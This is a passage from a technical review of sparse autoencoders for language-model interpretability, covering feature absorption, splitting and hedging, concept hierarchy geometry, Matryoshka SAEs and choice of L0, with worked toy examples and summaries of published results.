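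The corner's lower L1 doesn't depend on these particular numbers. For any shared part $\mathbf{a}$ and offset $\mathbf{b}$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}\| \le \|\mathbf{a}\| + \|\mathbf{b}\|,$$

with equality only if the two vectors point in the same direction. The left side is the L1 of a corner and the right side is the L1 of a parent plus an offset. This is the same saving as in the absorption proof.

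The inequality also holds when the parts of the bird vector don't meet at a right angle. The corner's penalty would be 6.1 at 60 degrees and 3.6 at 120 degrees, compared with 7 for the parent plus offset. An SAE's tendency to use corners is therefore not evidence for or against the polytope theory. The angle and the lengths only determine how much smaller the corner's penalty is. At a right angle, the penalty for the parent plus offset is at most 41% higher than the corner's, which happens when the two parts are equally long. In the 3-4-5 example it is 40% higher.

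Deeper hierarchies increase the difference. One corner latent can represent an owl vector of length 13 with an L1 of 13, while three latents need a total L1 of $3 + 4 + 12 = 19$.

### Splitting and absorption as one process

Suppose an SAE has only the parent latent and can add one latent for birds. With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, a latent along the bird offset reduces the loss by $(4 - \lambda/2)^2$ per bird token. A latent along the corner reduces it by $16 - 2\lambda$, because it replaces the parent latent instead of firing alongside it. At $\lambda = 1$ the reductions are 12.25 and 14. Above $\lambda = 6$ the penalty keeps the parent latent at zero, and the corner latent's reduction becomes $(5 - \lambda/2)^2$. The corner latent reduces the loss more for any $\lambda$ below 10, and above that neither latent reduces it.

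Once the SAE has a bird corner, the parent latent has to stay silent on birds, or the reconstruction would include the animal part twice. Every new corner therefore takes one more kind away from the parent. Take a made-up family of 100 kinds, in which the $i$-th most common appears $1/i$ as often as the most common. If the SAE adds corners in order of frequency, the parent latent's recall falls as follows:

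| Kinds with their own corner | Share of animal mentions on which the parent latent fires |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 50 | 13% |

The parent latent's precision stays at 100% throughout. Splitting and absorption are then the same event, because adding a corner for a child also leaves a gap in what the parent covers. A clean partition, such as uppercase L and lowercase l, is the special case in which every child has a corner and the parent has nothing left to cover. This would explain why absorption increases with SAE width in SAEBench.

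The parent latent's decoder can stay close to the true concept direction while the latent's recall falls. For an animal latent, the best single direction for the kinds of animal it still covers is their average. If 100 equally common kinds remain, with offsets perpendicular to each other, this average has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the true animal direction. With two kinds left, the similarity is 0.73, so the decoder tilts noticeably only when few kinds remain.

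The parent can return in a larger SAE. On all three hierarchies that Peng and colleagues tested (word prefixes, geography and species), SAEs with 65,000 or 131,000 latents recovered every level best, including the parents. Those SAEs had more slots per input than the smallest ones, which weakens the argument for corners.

### Should "bird" include "animal"?

In Park, Choe and colleagues' theory, the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular offset. The decoder of a fully absorbing bird latent points along exactly this sum. By their definition, then, it points in the bird direction, and its "animal" component is part of that direction rather than contamination.

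The difference matters when someone adds a vector to the model's final activation to change its output. Adding the full bird vector makes bird words more likely and doesn't change the odds of "dog" relative to "car". Adding the offset also makes bird words more likely, but it lowers the odds of "dog" relative to "car", because the offset represents the contrast between birds and other animals rather than the concept "bird".

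On this view, the mistake in absorption is that people label the parent latent "animal" when it means "animal without a corner of its own". People don't make this mistake with a corners-only dictionary, because none of its latents looks like a general animal detector. No information is missing in either case, since a bird corner that fires at 5 contributes $5 \times 3/5 = 3$ along the animal direction, as much as a parent latent would. But monitoring "animal" with a single latent, or removing it by switching one latent off, requires a parent latent that fires on every animal.

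Park, Choe and colleagues point out that SAEs usually look for separate features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird", whose full vectors are strongly collinear and may be hard to disentangle. They recommend using offsets instead, and argue that a representation made of "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" would be "cleanly separated and equally interpretable".

Collinearity doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, though. An ordinary SAE wouldn't learn the offsets even if they were easy to find, because their penalty is 7 instead of 5. Getting offsets requires changing the encoder or the loss. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), for example, uses an encoder that selects latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over.

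*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) adds a penalty to the SAE's training loss. A meta-SAE, like the one that decomposed "Einstein", trains alongside the main SAE, and the penalty is higher when the main SAE's decoder directions are easy to rebuild from a few shared ones. It should affect corners from one family, since a single animal direction helps to rebuild all of them. On GPT-2 large, the penalty reduced the latents' mean $|\phi|$, a correlation coefficient for yes-or-no variables, by 7.5%. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the same SAE without the penalty. Both effects are modest, and the experiment wasn't specifically about hierarchies.

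A latent for an offset would be more useful if several families could share it. For example, one latent for "young" might separate "puppy" from "dog" and "kitten" from "cat". Gangloff looked for this kind of reuse in 21 pairs of mathematical structures whose definitions differ by a single requirement, such as having inverses. Offsets that added the same requirement had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.005 to 0.014 for different requirements. An SAE would therefore need a separate latent for nearly every one of these offsets, though the sample is small and mathematical definitions may be unusual.

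### Firing on animals but not on birds

The absorbed mixture needs a parent latent that fires on animals in general but not on birds. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove when such a latent can exist. They treat a concept as a set of examples. One ReLU latent can fire on every member and on no non-member if and only if the convex hull of the members doesn't meet the convex hull of the non-members. (To be precise, the non-members' hull includes its boundary.)

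A ReLU latent fires wherever $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$ is positive, which is one side of a flat boundary. If two points lie on that side, so does every point between them. A latent that fires on two members of a category therefore also fires on any non-member that lies between them.

For "animal but not bird", the members in the example are mammals and fish. The non-members are birds and everything that isn't an animal, which we can place at zero. If the offsets are perpendicular to each other, the two hulls don't meet, and the weights $\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{bird}}$ with no bias do the job:

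| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Mammal or fish | 9 |
| Bird | 9 − 16 = −7 |
| Not an animal | 0 |

If the kinds and the non-animals together form a simplex, one latent can cover any selection of kinds and skip the others, because a weighted sum plus a bias can take any values we choose at the corners of a simplex. It could fire on eagles and gulls but not on owls, even if that grouping doesn't match WordNet's hierarchy.

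The exception is harder to make when the skipped children surround the remainder. Suppose all three kinds have corners and the parent latent must cover only mentions of animals of no particular kind, whose vector is $\mathbf{a}$. A single ReLU latent can still do this if the offsets are perpendicular. But if the offsets point 120 degrees apart and cancel out, $\mathbf{a}$ is the average of the three corners. It then lies inside the non-members' hull, so no single ReLU latent can fire on it without also firing on a non-member.

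Zhang, Lin and colleagues also consider rules that require all of a chosen set of latents to fire, which can do more than a single latent. Such a rule can work whenever no non-members lie inside the hull of the members or arbitrarily close to it. It can therefore handle the surrounded point $\mathbf{a}$, where three latents would be enough, each excluding one kind. But if a bat's vector lay between a swallow's and an owl's, no rule of this type could include both birds and exclude the bat. Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore warn that splitting doesn't solve every case, especially when it has to separate a child from the rest of its parent.

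They illustrated the difference by training SAEs on clusters of points in a plane. For a cluster at the edge, one ReLU latent could reach an F1 of 1. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single latent in one SAE had an F1 of 0.41, while seven latents combined reached 0.89.

These theorems show which latents could exist, but they don't predict which ones training will find. They also don't cover TopK SAEs, where whether a latent fires depends on how strongly the other latents activate. For instance, the gaps in Gemma's TopK SAEs came mostly from competition for slots and didn't need an exception in the encoder.

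Real latents also nest far less neatly than the concepts they track. In 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang, Lin and colleagues matched each prefix (such as "s" or "st") to the latent with the fewest active tokens that still fired on at least 70% of the prefix's tokens. Among 58,104 pairs in which one prefix extended the other, the longer prefix's latent fired on a strict subset of the shorter one's tokens in only 0.8%, and both prefixes had the same latent in 39%. The latents that absorbed letters were rarely clean children either, so describing an absorbing latent as a corner is an idealisation. For example, one that absorbed many S words tracked the fragment "st" and also fired on "estanding".

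### When the children lose their latents

So far, each token has referred to one kind of animal, but an activation may represent several at once, for example when a passage compares birds with mammals. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues analyse this case in *HiPACE*. They use "absorption" to mean that the children collapse into a shared parent latent, which is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues mean.

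Their artificial data resemble the 3-4-5 example. The parent is a vector $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, and each child is $\mathbf{v} + \alpha\mathbf{r}_i$, where $\alpha$ is the length of the offset. The offset directions $\mathbf{r}_i$ are perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ and to each other. Each child is present independently with the same probability, and the activation is the sum of those present. With $k$ children present, it is

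$$\mathbf{x} = k\,\mathbf{v} + \alpha\sum_{i\ \text{present}} \mathbf{r}_i.$$

With an L0 penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, the loss is $k\lambda$ using $k$ corner latents and $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$ using the parent alone. The parent therefore gives the lower loss when $\lambda$ exceeds the threshold given earlier, $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$.

With two children present, the comparison is $2\lambda$ against $\lambda + 2\alpha^2$, so the threshold is $2\alpha^2$. With five, it is $5\lambda$ against $\lambda + 5\alpha^2$, and the threshold falls to $1.25\alpha^2$. For offsets of length 4, these thresholds are 32 and 20. An SAE therefore stops distinguishing the children at a lower sparsity penalty when more of them appear together.

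Under this penalty, a dictionary that combines a parent latent with some of the offsets never does better than both the parent alone and the corners alone. With five children present, using a parent and two offsets gives a loss of $3\lambda + 3\alpha^2$. This is lower than the loss for the parent alone only if $\lambda < \alpha^2$, and lower than the loss for five corners only if $\lambda > 1.5\alpha^2$.

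The result changes under a fixed limit on active latents. Suppose five children are present but only three latents can be active. A short calculation, not in the paper, shows that a parent and two offsets reconstruct the activation better than three corners whenever the offsets are shorter than the shared part. A TopK SAE might therefore keep a general parent latent if members of a family often appear together.

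Zhang, Yuan and colleagues calculated the loss of the two pure strategies on simulated data for 30 combinations of family size and offset length. The penalty at which the parent had the lower loss on half of the relevant samples was always within 15% of the prediction. This confirms the formula and its averaging, but didn't involve training an SAE. When they trained TopK SAEs on simulated data, the switch came within one step of the predicted limit in 12 of 16 settings. The four exceptions were all in the largest families, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside offsets.

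A test on Pythia-160M used public TopK SAEs and WordNet families of 4 to 10 children. It measured how much better the decoder directions match a family's shared direction than they match its individual children. The theory predicts a larger gap in families with a lower threshold. After controlling for family size, the correlation between gap and threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11 on the 50 families used to develop the measure. The correlations were only slightly weaker on the held-out families (75 at layer 6 and 41 at layer 11), and none of 500 random regroupings of children matched the held-out results.

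However, once family size is held constant, the estimated threshold depends almost entirely on the size of the offsets. The correlations therefore show that families with similar members have decoder directions closer to what the members share. That fits the theory, but other explanations would predict it too, and the correlations don't involve the formula's most distinctive variable, the number of children present at once. The measure also used the family's mean direction at layer 6 but its first principal component at layer 11, where the mean didn't beat the random groupings.

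This test also replaced one that Zhang, Yuan and colleagues had preregistered. They had planned to measure how often a family's words share the same strongest latent, and had defined success as a correlation of −0.6 or below. The result was +0.41. They attributed this mainly to family size, since any one latent is more likely to be the strongest on most of the words in a small family, and then developed the decoder measure. To their credit, they report the failure in full and settled on the new procedure before scoring the held-out families. But results from a single small model, using a replacement measure, give limited support for a general theory.

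A final experiment added directions to the model's activations at layer 6. A family's parent direction and its child directions both raised the parent category's score by a median of 0.052, while random directions had almost no effect. Corners would behave this way because each child's vector contains the parent's.

### Inner layers without whitening

Park, Choe and colleagues' results apply to whitened vectors in the final layer, but most SAEs read from inner layers, and their loss uses ordinary, unwhitened distances. Whitening stretches some directions and shrinks others, so it changes angles and L1 penalties.

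A two-dimensional example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the whitened parent is $(1, 1)$ and the perpendicular offset is $(1, -1)$. The corner is $(2, 0)$ and has an L1 of 2, compared with 2.83 for the two parts, a reduction of 29%. If the original space stretches the horizontal axis by a factor of three, the parts become $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, only 37 degrees apart. The corner then has an L1 of 6 and the parts 6.32, so the reduction shrinks to 5%. If the space stretches the vertical axis by the same factor instead, the reduction grows to 68%. The corner has the lower L1 in all three cases, but we can't determine the size of the reduction in the original space from results in the whitened space alone.

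The best evidence of a similar geometry in inner layers comes from Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They studied 25 image models and 19 language models, and represented each concept by the average of its members' hidden states, which they reduced to fewer dimensions and then whitened. Averaged over layers and WordNet pairs, the cosine similarity was about 0.72 between parent and child, near zero between the parent and the child's offset, and about −0.30 between the offsets of siblings. The pattern appeared at every layer.

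If the shared part and the offset are exactly orthogonal, a cosine of 0.72 means they are almost equally long, which is when using one latent for their sum, instead of one for each, saves the most L1. The negative value for siblings suggests that their offsets partly cancel, as in the case where one latent can't stay inactive on every child.

But averaging can produce much of this pattern by itself. If a parent's vector is the average of its children's, the children's offsets from it must add up to zero. Their average dot product with the parent is then zero, and four equally long offsets would have an average cosine of −0.33 with each other. The same objection applies to overlapping word lists in the final layer, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* adds that word counts alone could produce a similar geometry.

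Without whitening, concepts overlap more. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, from the hidden states of two Llama models. Three components accounted for more than 45% of the axes' variance in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if the axes were perpendicular. Pushing a word along one axis also changed how the model rated it on the others, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the axes. For example, moving "piano" towards "beautiful" would tend to make the model rate it as softer too. These axes contrast opposites rather than parent and child concepts, but their overlap makes it risky to assume right angles in the unwhitened space where SAEs work.

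Research on decoder directions has mostly looked at patterns larger than feature families. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma-2-2B for parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". Their first search, among SAE decoder directions, found mostly noise. In the model's early activations, they then found that properties unrelated to meaning, such as word length, were distorting the parallelograms. Removing these properties with linear discriminant analysis made the parallelograms much clearer. The same kind of distortion might obscure offsets in an SAE's raw decoder directions.

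Li and colleagues also grouped the 16,000 latents of a layer-12 SAE by how often they fired in the same 256-token stretch of text. The groups matched the latents' geometry far better than chance. For instance, latents for code and mathematics pointed in similar directions. Latents that point to corners would contribute to this pattern, because siblings share their parent's component. But these groups cover whole types of document, so the pattern may reflect topic or style more than hierarchies of concepts such as kinds of animal.

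Two other results are more relevant to individual families. Michaud and colleagues found that nearest neighbours among Gemma Scope's layer-12 decoder directions were much more similar than random vectors, though rarely almost identical. Corners with a cosine similarity of 0.36 to 0.6 would fit this description. Leask and colleagues decomposed an "Einstein" latent into "scientist", "German" and other parts, which is also what one would expect of a corner. Neither result rules out that some latents in the same SAE are offsets.

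Cao and colleagues designed an SAE to learn hierarchies, then plotted GPT-2 Small activations for a parent latent's children in two dimensions, along with the children's encoder directions. In two of their three examples, the directions pointed towards the right clusters. In the third, one direction pointed the opposite way, which they attribute to overlap between the children or to a poor choice of dimensions.

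*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for polytopes in inner layers more systematically. It sums the contributions of a cluster of related latents to each activation, then fits simplices with different numbers of corners to the result. Applied to WordNet families, a method like this could show whether the contributions of "bird", "mammal" and "fish" latents form a triangle. It wouldn't show how the SAE divides the family among its latents, because all three dictionaries can produce the same sum. To find that out, one would have to compare each child latent's decoder with both the child's full vector and its offset, using vectors estimated in the same unwhitened layer.

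## Nested dictionaries and the opposite error of narrow ones

An ordinary SAE reaches a lower loss with corner latents than with a parent latent and offsets, so keeping a general "animal" latent in a large dictionary requires a different training objective. Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first few thousand latents of a single large dictionary must also work as an SAE on their own. This greatly reduces absorption, but the inner parts of a Matryoshka SAE suffer from feature hedging, an error characteristic of small dictionaries.

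### One dictionary, several reconstructions

A Matryoshka SAE has the usual encoder and decoder. The difference is that its latents have a fixed order, and training uses a list of prefix sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n = M$. For each size $m$, the SAE reconstructs the activation from the first $m$ latents alone:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

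The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m} \Big( \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f_1, \dots, f_m) \Big).$$

The first latents contribute to every reconstruction, while the last contribute only to the full one, so a latent that is useful on many inputs belongs near the front.

Suppose the animal family has 100 equally common kinds, each with a shared part of length 3 and a perpendicular offset of length 4, and the smallest prefix has room for only one animal latent. A latent along the shared part lowers the squared error by 9 on every animal. A latent along the bird corner lowers it by 25 on birds but by at most 3.24 on any other kind, for an average of about 3.5, so the latent in the smallest prefix should be a parent.

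Now let the full dictionary add a latent for birds. In an ordinary SAE, the parent could then fall silent on birds at no cost in reconstruction. Here the smallest prefix still has to reconstruct birds without the new latent:

| On a bird token | Parent fires, plus an offset latent | Parent silent, plus a corner latent |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the inner prefix | 16 | 25 |
| Squared error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
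| L1, added over both levels | 3 + 7 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Absorption now reduces the penalty by $5\lambda$ but adds 9 to the squared error, so it lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is above 1.8. In the ordinary SAE, it lowered the loss for any positive $\lambda$. The threshold rises to about 2.4 if we account for how the penalty shrinks activations.

### From a feature tree to Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with a tree of features in 20 dimensions, where a feature could be present only if its parent was. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. Parent latents in the ordinary SAE stopped firing when their children were present, while those in the Matryoshka SAE kept firing, and its decoder directions matched the true features with only small errors.

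Their second test used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had a separate latent for each name and a female-names latent that still fired on both.

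The main experiment was on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs had 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 inside the full dictionary. The comparison below is with a BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 40, using the first-letter test for absorption:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

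That improvement is large compared with the loss of two percentage points in reconstruction. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, its prediction loss was about the same with either SAE at the larger L0s. The nested SAE took about 50% longer to train.

The Matryoshka decoder directions also had less in common. In a separate pair of SAEs with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka decoder directions, compared with 55% in the BatchTopK ones. We would expect this difference if fewer Matryoshka latents were corners that each contain a copy of their parent.

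Matryoshka SAEs showed no such benefit on small models trained only to play chess or Othello. They recovered the state of the board about as well as other designs at low L0 and somewhat worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the high L0s were too large for the chess model, whose activations have only 512 dimensions.

### Probing and concept erasure

Lower absorption should make single latents more useful. Bussmann and colleagues tested this in two ways, one of which was sparse probing. They chose the best latent for each of 35 classification tasks, on subjects such as professions, sentiment and programming languages, and Matryoshka SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level.

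The other tests measured concept erasure. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), a classifier learns to recognise a profession from data in which profession and gender always go together. Researchers then switch off the latents most associated with gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising profession alone. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they switch off the latents for one class and check that only that class's probe gets worse. Matryoshka SAEs clearly outperformed all the other designs on both tests.

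I would put little weight on the erasure results. Chanin later audited the two metrics behind them, SCR and TPP, and recommended against using either. A perfect SAE, built from the true features of an artificial dataset, scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores fell during training when the test removed 50 or more latents, which would mean an SAE gets worse as it learns. Sparse probing did much better in the audit, especially a version with 113 datasets.

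The audit also shows that small differences between Matryoshka SAEs are hard to interpret. Chanin trained four variants with different numbers of prefixes, three times each. Differences between the variants were distinguishable from noise on only seven of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction.

Artificial data avoid some of these problems because the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about two-thirds of the features arranged in trees. The SAEs trained on it had 4,096 latents, too few to cover every feature, as is probably also true of SAEs trained on language models. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the data poorly but had the best latents of the five designs. The F1 of these latents as detectors of the true features peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes.

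*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same benchmark and got the opposite ranking. The average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.31 to 0.38 for Matryoshka SAEs, the lowest of four designs, and 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK. The two studies used different measures and training settings. The settings may matter more, because BatchTopK, a close relative of TopK, scored only 0.32 to 0.49 in the second study. So the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on this benchmark seems to depend on the training settings.

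### One latent for two features

Some of the remaining errors come from the nesting itself, for a reason Chanin and colleagues describe in *Feature Hedging*. When an SAE has too few latents for its features, a latent can lower reconstruction error by pointing towards a mixture of correlated features instead of a single feature.

Their simplest example has one latent and two features with perpendicular unit directions $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$. As in the toy model of absorption, the parent $\mathbf{f}_1$ appears alone with probability $p_{10} = 0.20$ and together with its child $\mathbf{f}_2$ with probability $p_{11} = 0.05$.

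We can work out the best direction if the encoder and decoder are the same and there are no biases. Let the latent point along $\cos\theta\,\mathbf{f}_1 + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{f}_2$, so that $\theta = 0$ gives the pure parent direction.

- If the parent is alone, the latent fires at $\cos\theta$ and leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$.
- If both features are present, it fires at $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ and leaves $2 - (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 = 1 - \sin 2\theta$.

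The average error is $p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$, which is lowest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,p_{11}}{p_{10}}.$$

The pure parent is therefore never the best choice if the child ever occurs. With these probabilities, $\theta$ is about 13 degrees and the child's share of the direction is 0.24 times the parent's. Chanin and colleagues found a ratio of about 0.25 in the SAE they trained. If the parent appeared alone on 10% of inputs and with the child on 30%, the ratio would be 0.85, close to an equal mixture.

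A stronger L1 penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it includes the child. Including the child does change what the latent's activation means. In the first example, the latent fires about 24% more strongly when the child is present, although the parent's strength is the same.

Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. When the two features were positively correlated but not hierarchical, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't help. In both cases, an SAE with two latents recovered both features. When the features were independent, the latent didn't mix them, but the decoder bias included the missing feature at its average strength.

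The same thing happens in the 3-4-5 family if a single latent has to cover equally common birds, mammals and fish whose offsets are perpendicular. Pointing the latent along the average of the three corners lowers the squared error from 16 to 10.7, but the latent then has a cosine similarity of only 0.79 with the true "animal" direction. Hedging distorts a parent most when a few children dominate the family, and not at all if the children's offsets cancel out.

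### Telling hedging from absorption

For a parent and child, the two errors differ in almost every respect:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | One for the parent only |
| Worst in | Wide SAEs | Narrow SAEs |
| Relation it requires | Child implies parent | Any correlation |
| Parent latent's encoder | Negative child component | Positive child component |
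| Parent latent's decoder | Unchanged | Positive child component |

Making an SAE narrower to avoid absorption therefore causes more hedging, and making it wider to avoid hedging causes more absorption.

The last row of the table suggests a way to measure hedging in a real SAE. If an old latent's decoder contains a component of a feature that had no latent, giving that feature its own latent should remove the component. Absorption wouldn't have this effect, since it changes the parent's encoder. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and compared its old decoder directions with those of a copy given the same extra training but no new latents. Their "hedging degree" is the part of the difference that lies along the new latents, minus the part that would lie along random directions.

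Among SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with between 128 and 65,536 latents, hedging was much higher in those with 4,096 or fewer, and it was still above zero at the largest size. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, perhaps because the L1 penalty discourages some positive mixtures.

In one case they added one latent to an SAE that had 8,192. The new latent fired on code that loads CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mostly to link style sheets. The old latent had apparently been representing "rel" together with part of its most common use.

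### Balancing the levels

The innermost level of a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow SAE, so it should show hedging. In Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment it had 2,048 latents, well within the range where Chanin and colleagues found heavy hedging. The later levels can't simply fix this, because changing an inner latent to match its true feature would raise the inner level's error.

However, hedging and absorption push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so they might cancel out in the right mixture. Chanin and colleagues gave each level's loss a weight $\beta_m$ to control the mixture. Equal weights give the standard Matryoshka SAE, and zero weight on all the inner levels gives an ordinary SAE.

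They tested this with one parent feature, present on 25% of inputs, and three child features, each present on 15% of the inputs containing the parent. The inner level had a single latent. The SAE showed absorption when that level had no weight, and the latent showed hedging when the inner level alone determined it. With a weight of 0.25 on the inner level, the SAE recovered all four features almost perfectly.

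Finding a balance is unusually easy when the children are equally common. When the children appeared on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. At the best value, about 0.17, the parent latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child and was slightly suppressed on the rarest. Real families are at least this uneven, so a perfect balance would probably need separate weights for individual latents.

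On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and made each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of about 0.75 gave better sparse probing, less splitting and better TPP scores than a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE, and absorption stayed low. They trained ten SAEs for each setting, which makes the comparison more reliable than most. The TPP result adds little, given the problems with that metric. SCR scores were better at higher multiples.

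Bussmann and colleagues had also tried giving the inner levels less weight and advised against it, because absorption got worse. They weighted each level by the number of latents it added, which, with their usual five levels, gives the innermost level about a seventeenth of the outermost level's weight. A multiple of 0.75 gives it about a third. The two findings are compatible if a moderate reduction helps and a large one brings absorption back.

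### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can also hedge if it is allowed to use too few of them at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average input contains two. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all the features. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features took on a component of the first, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, the components were negative too.

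A larger example had 50 features, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The SAE's squared error was 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and the correct dictionary would rank below the wrong one on such a plot. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it regardless of initialization.

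Too high an L0 also produces mixtures but seems less harmful. At an L0 of 18, many latents in the same example were still correct. An SAE that started with too high an L0 and came down to 11 during training learned the right features, while one that started too low and rose to 11 remained partly wrong.

For a language model, researchers can only estimate the right L0 indirectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that contain pieces of the same features should have more similar directions, and in the artificial data this average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probing also worked best around that value. On Gemma the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, so the measure is better at ruling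 out low values than at finding the best one.

Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If the right L0 is about 200, their latents contain pieces of many correlated features. Adding such a latent to a model's activation would then promote all these features at once, including combinations that never occur together in text.

The estimate of 200 agrees reasonably well with measurements of first-letter latents in Gemma, where an L0 of 160 gave a better F1 than 40 or 640. But different latents may need different L0s. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some of Gemma's latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed.

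The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE may hedge for this reason as well. In one of Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs, the innermost level had a sixteenth of the full dictionary's latents, and an average of 22 were active, compared with 32 in the full dictionary. It still had to reconstruct the same activations.

### Matryoshka training in public SAEs

Matryoshka training has since moved from experiments into large public collections. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The largest dictionaries have about a million latents. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that the team used a version of the Matryoshka loss because earlier work had found it reduces absorption.

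The collection's evaluations cover reconstruction, how often latents fire and how well a language model can describe them, but not absorption or hedging. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help resolve feature splitting. The target L0s range from 10 to 150, all below the estimated best L0 of 200 for Gemma-2-2B, although the best value may differ between models.

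*a bunch of matryoshka saes* describes another public set, which covers every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-1B. The set's inner levels are narrower than Bussmann and colleagues' so that researchers can study the most frequent features more easily. If hedging depends on width as it did in ordinary SAEs, those levels should also show more hedging.

There is little direct evidence so far that the released SAEs order their latents from general to specific. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined which latents were involved when Gemma 3 judged summaries by different criteria, such as relevance. If early latents are general, the criteria should share more of them than of the later ones. The overlap was not clearly lowest among the last latents, and the paper found little support for the expected order. The test was coarse, though,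 because it divided each dictionary into five equal parts. With prefixes like those in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment, the first part would contain the two innermost levels and most of the third, so the test would miss any change between those levels.

Even a perfect ordering would only assign latents to levels. The Matryoshka loss doesn't encode that "owl" belongs under "bird" rather than "mammal", so a researcher still has to recover the families from firing patterns or decoder directions. Cao and colleagues instead build the parent-child links into the SAE, and report better splitting and absorption scores than for Matryoshka SAEs, especially with small dictionaries.

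## SAEs that store the hierarchy explicitly

An SAE can store a hierarchy explicitly by allowing the "owl" latent to fire only when the "bird" latent does. Several recent designs do this or something close to it. They weaken the incentive for absorption, and with some of them researchers don't have to recover the families afterwards. But an SAE with built-in families will produce families whether or not the language model has them, so we need separate evidence that they match anything in the model.

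### A small SAE inside each latent

Muchane and colleagues call their design a hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE. Its top level is an ordinary TopK SAE. Each top latent also has a small SAE of its own, whose 16 or 64 sublatents work in a subspace of four or eight dimensions. The output for an activation $\mathbf{x}$ is

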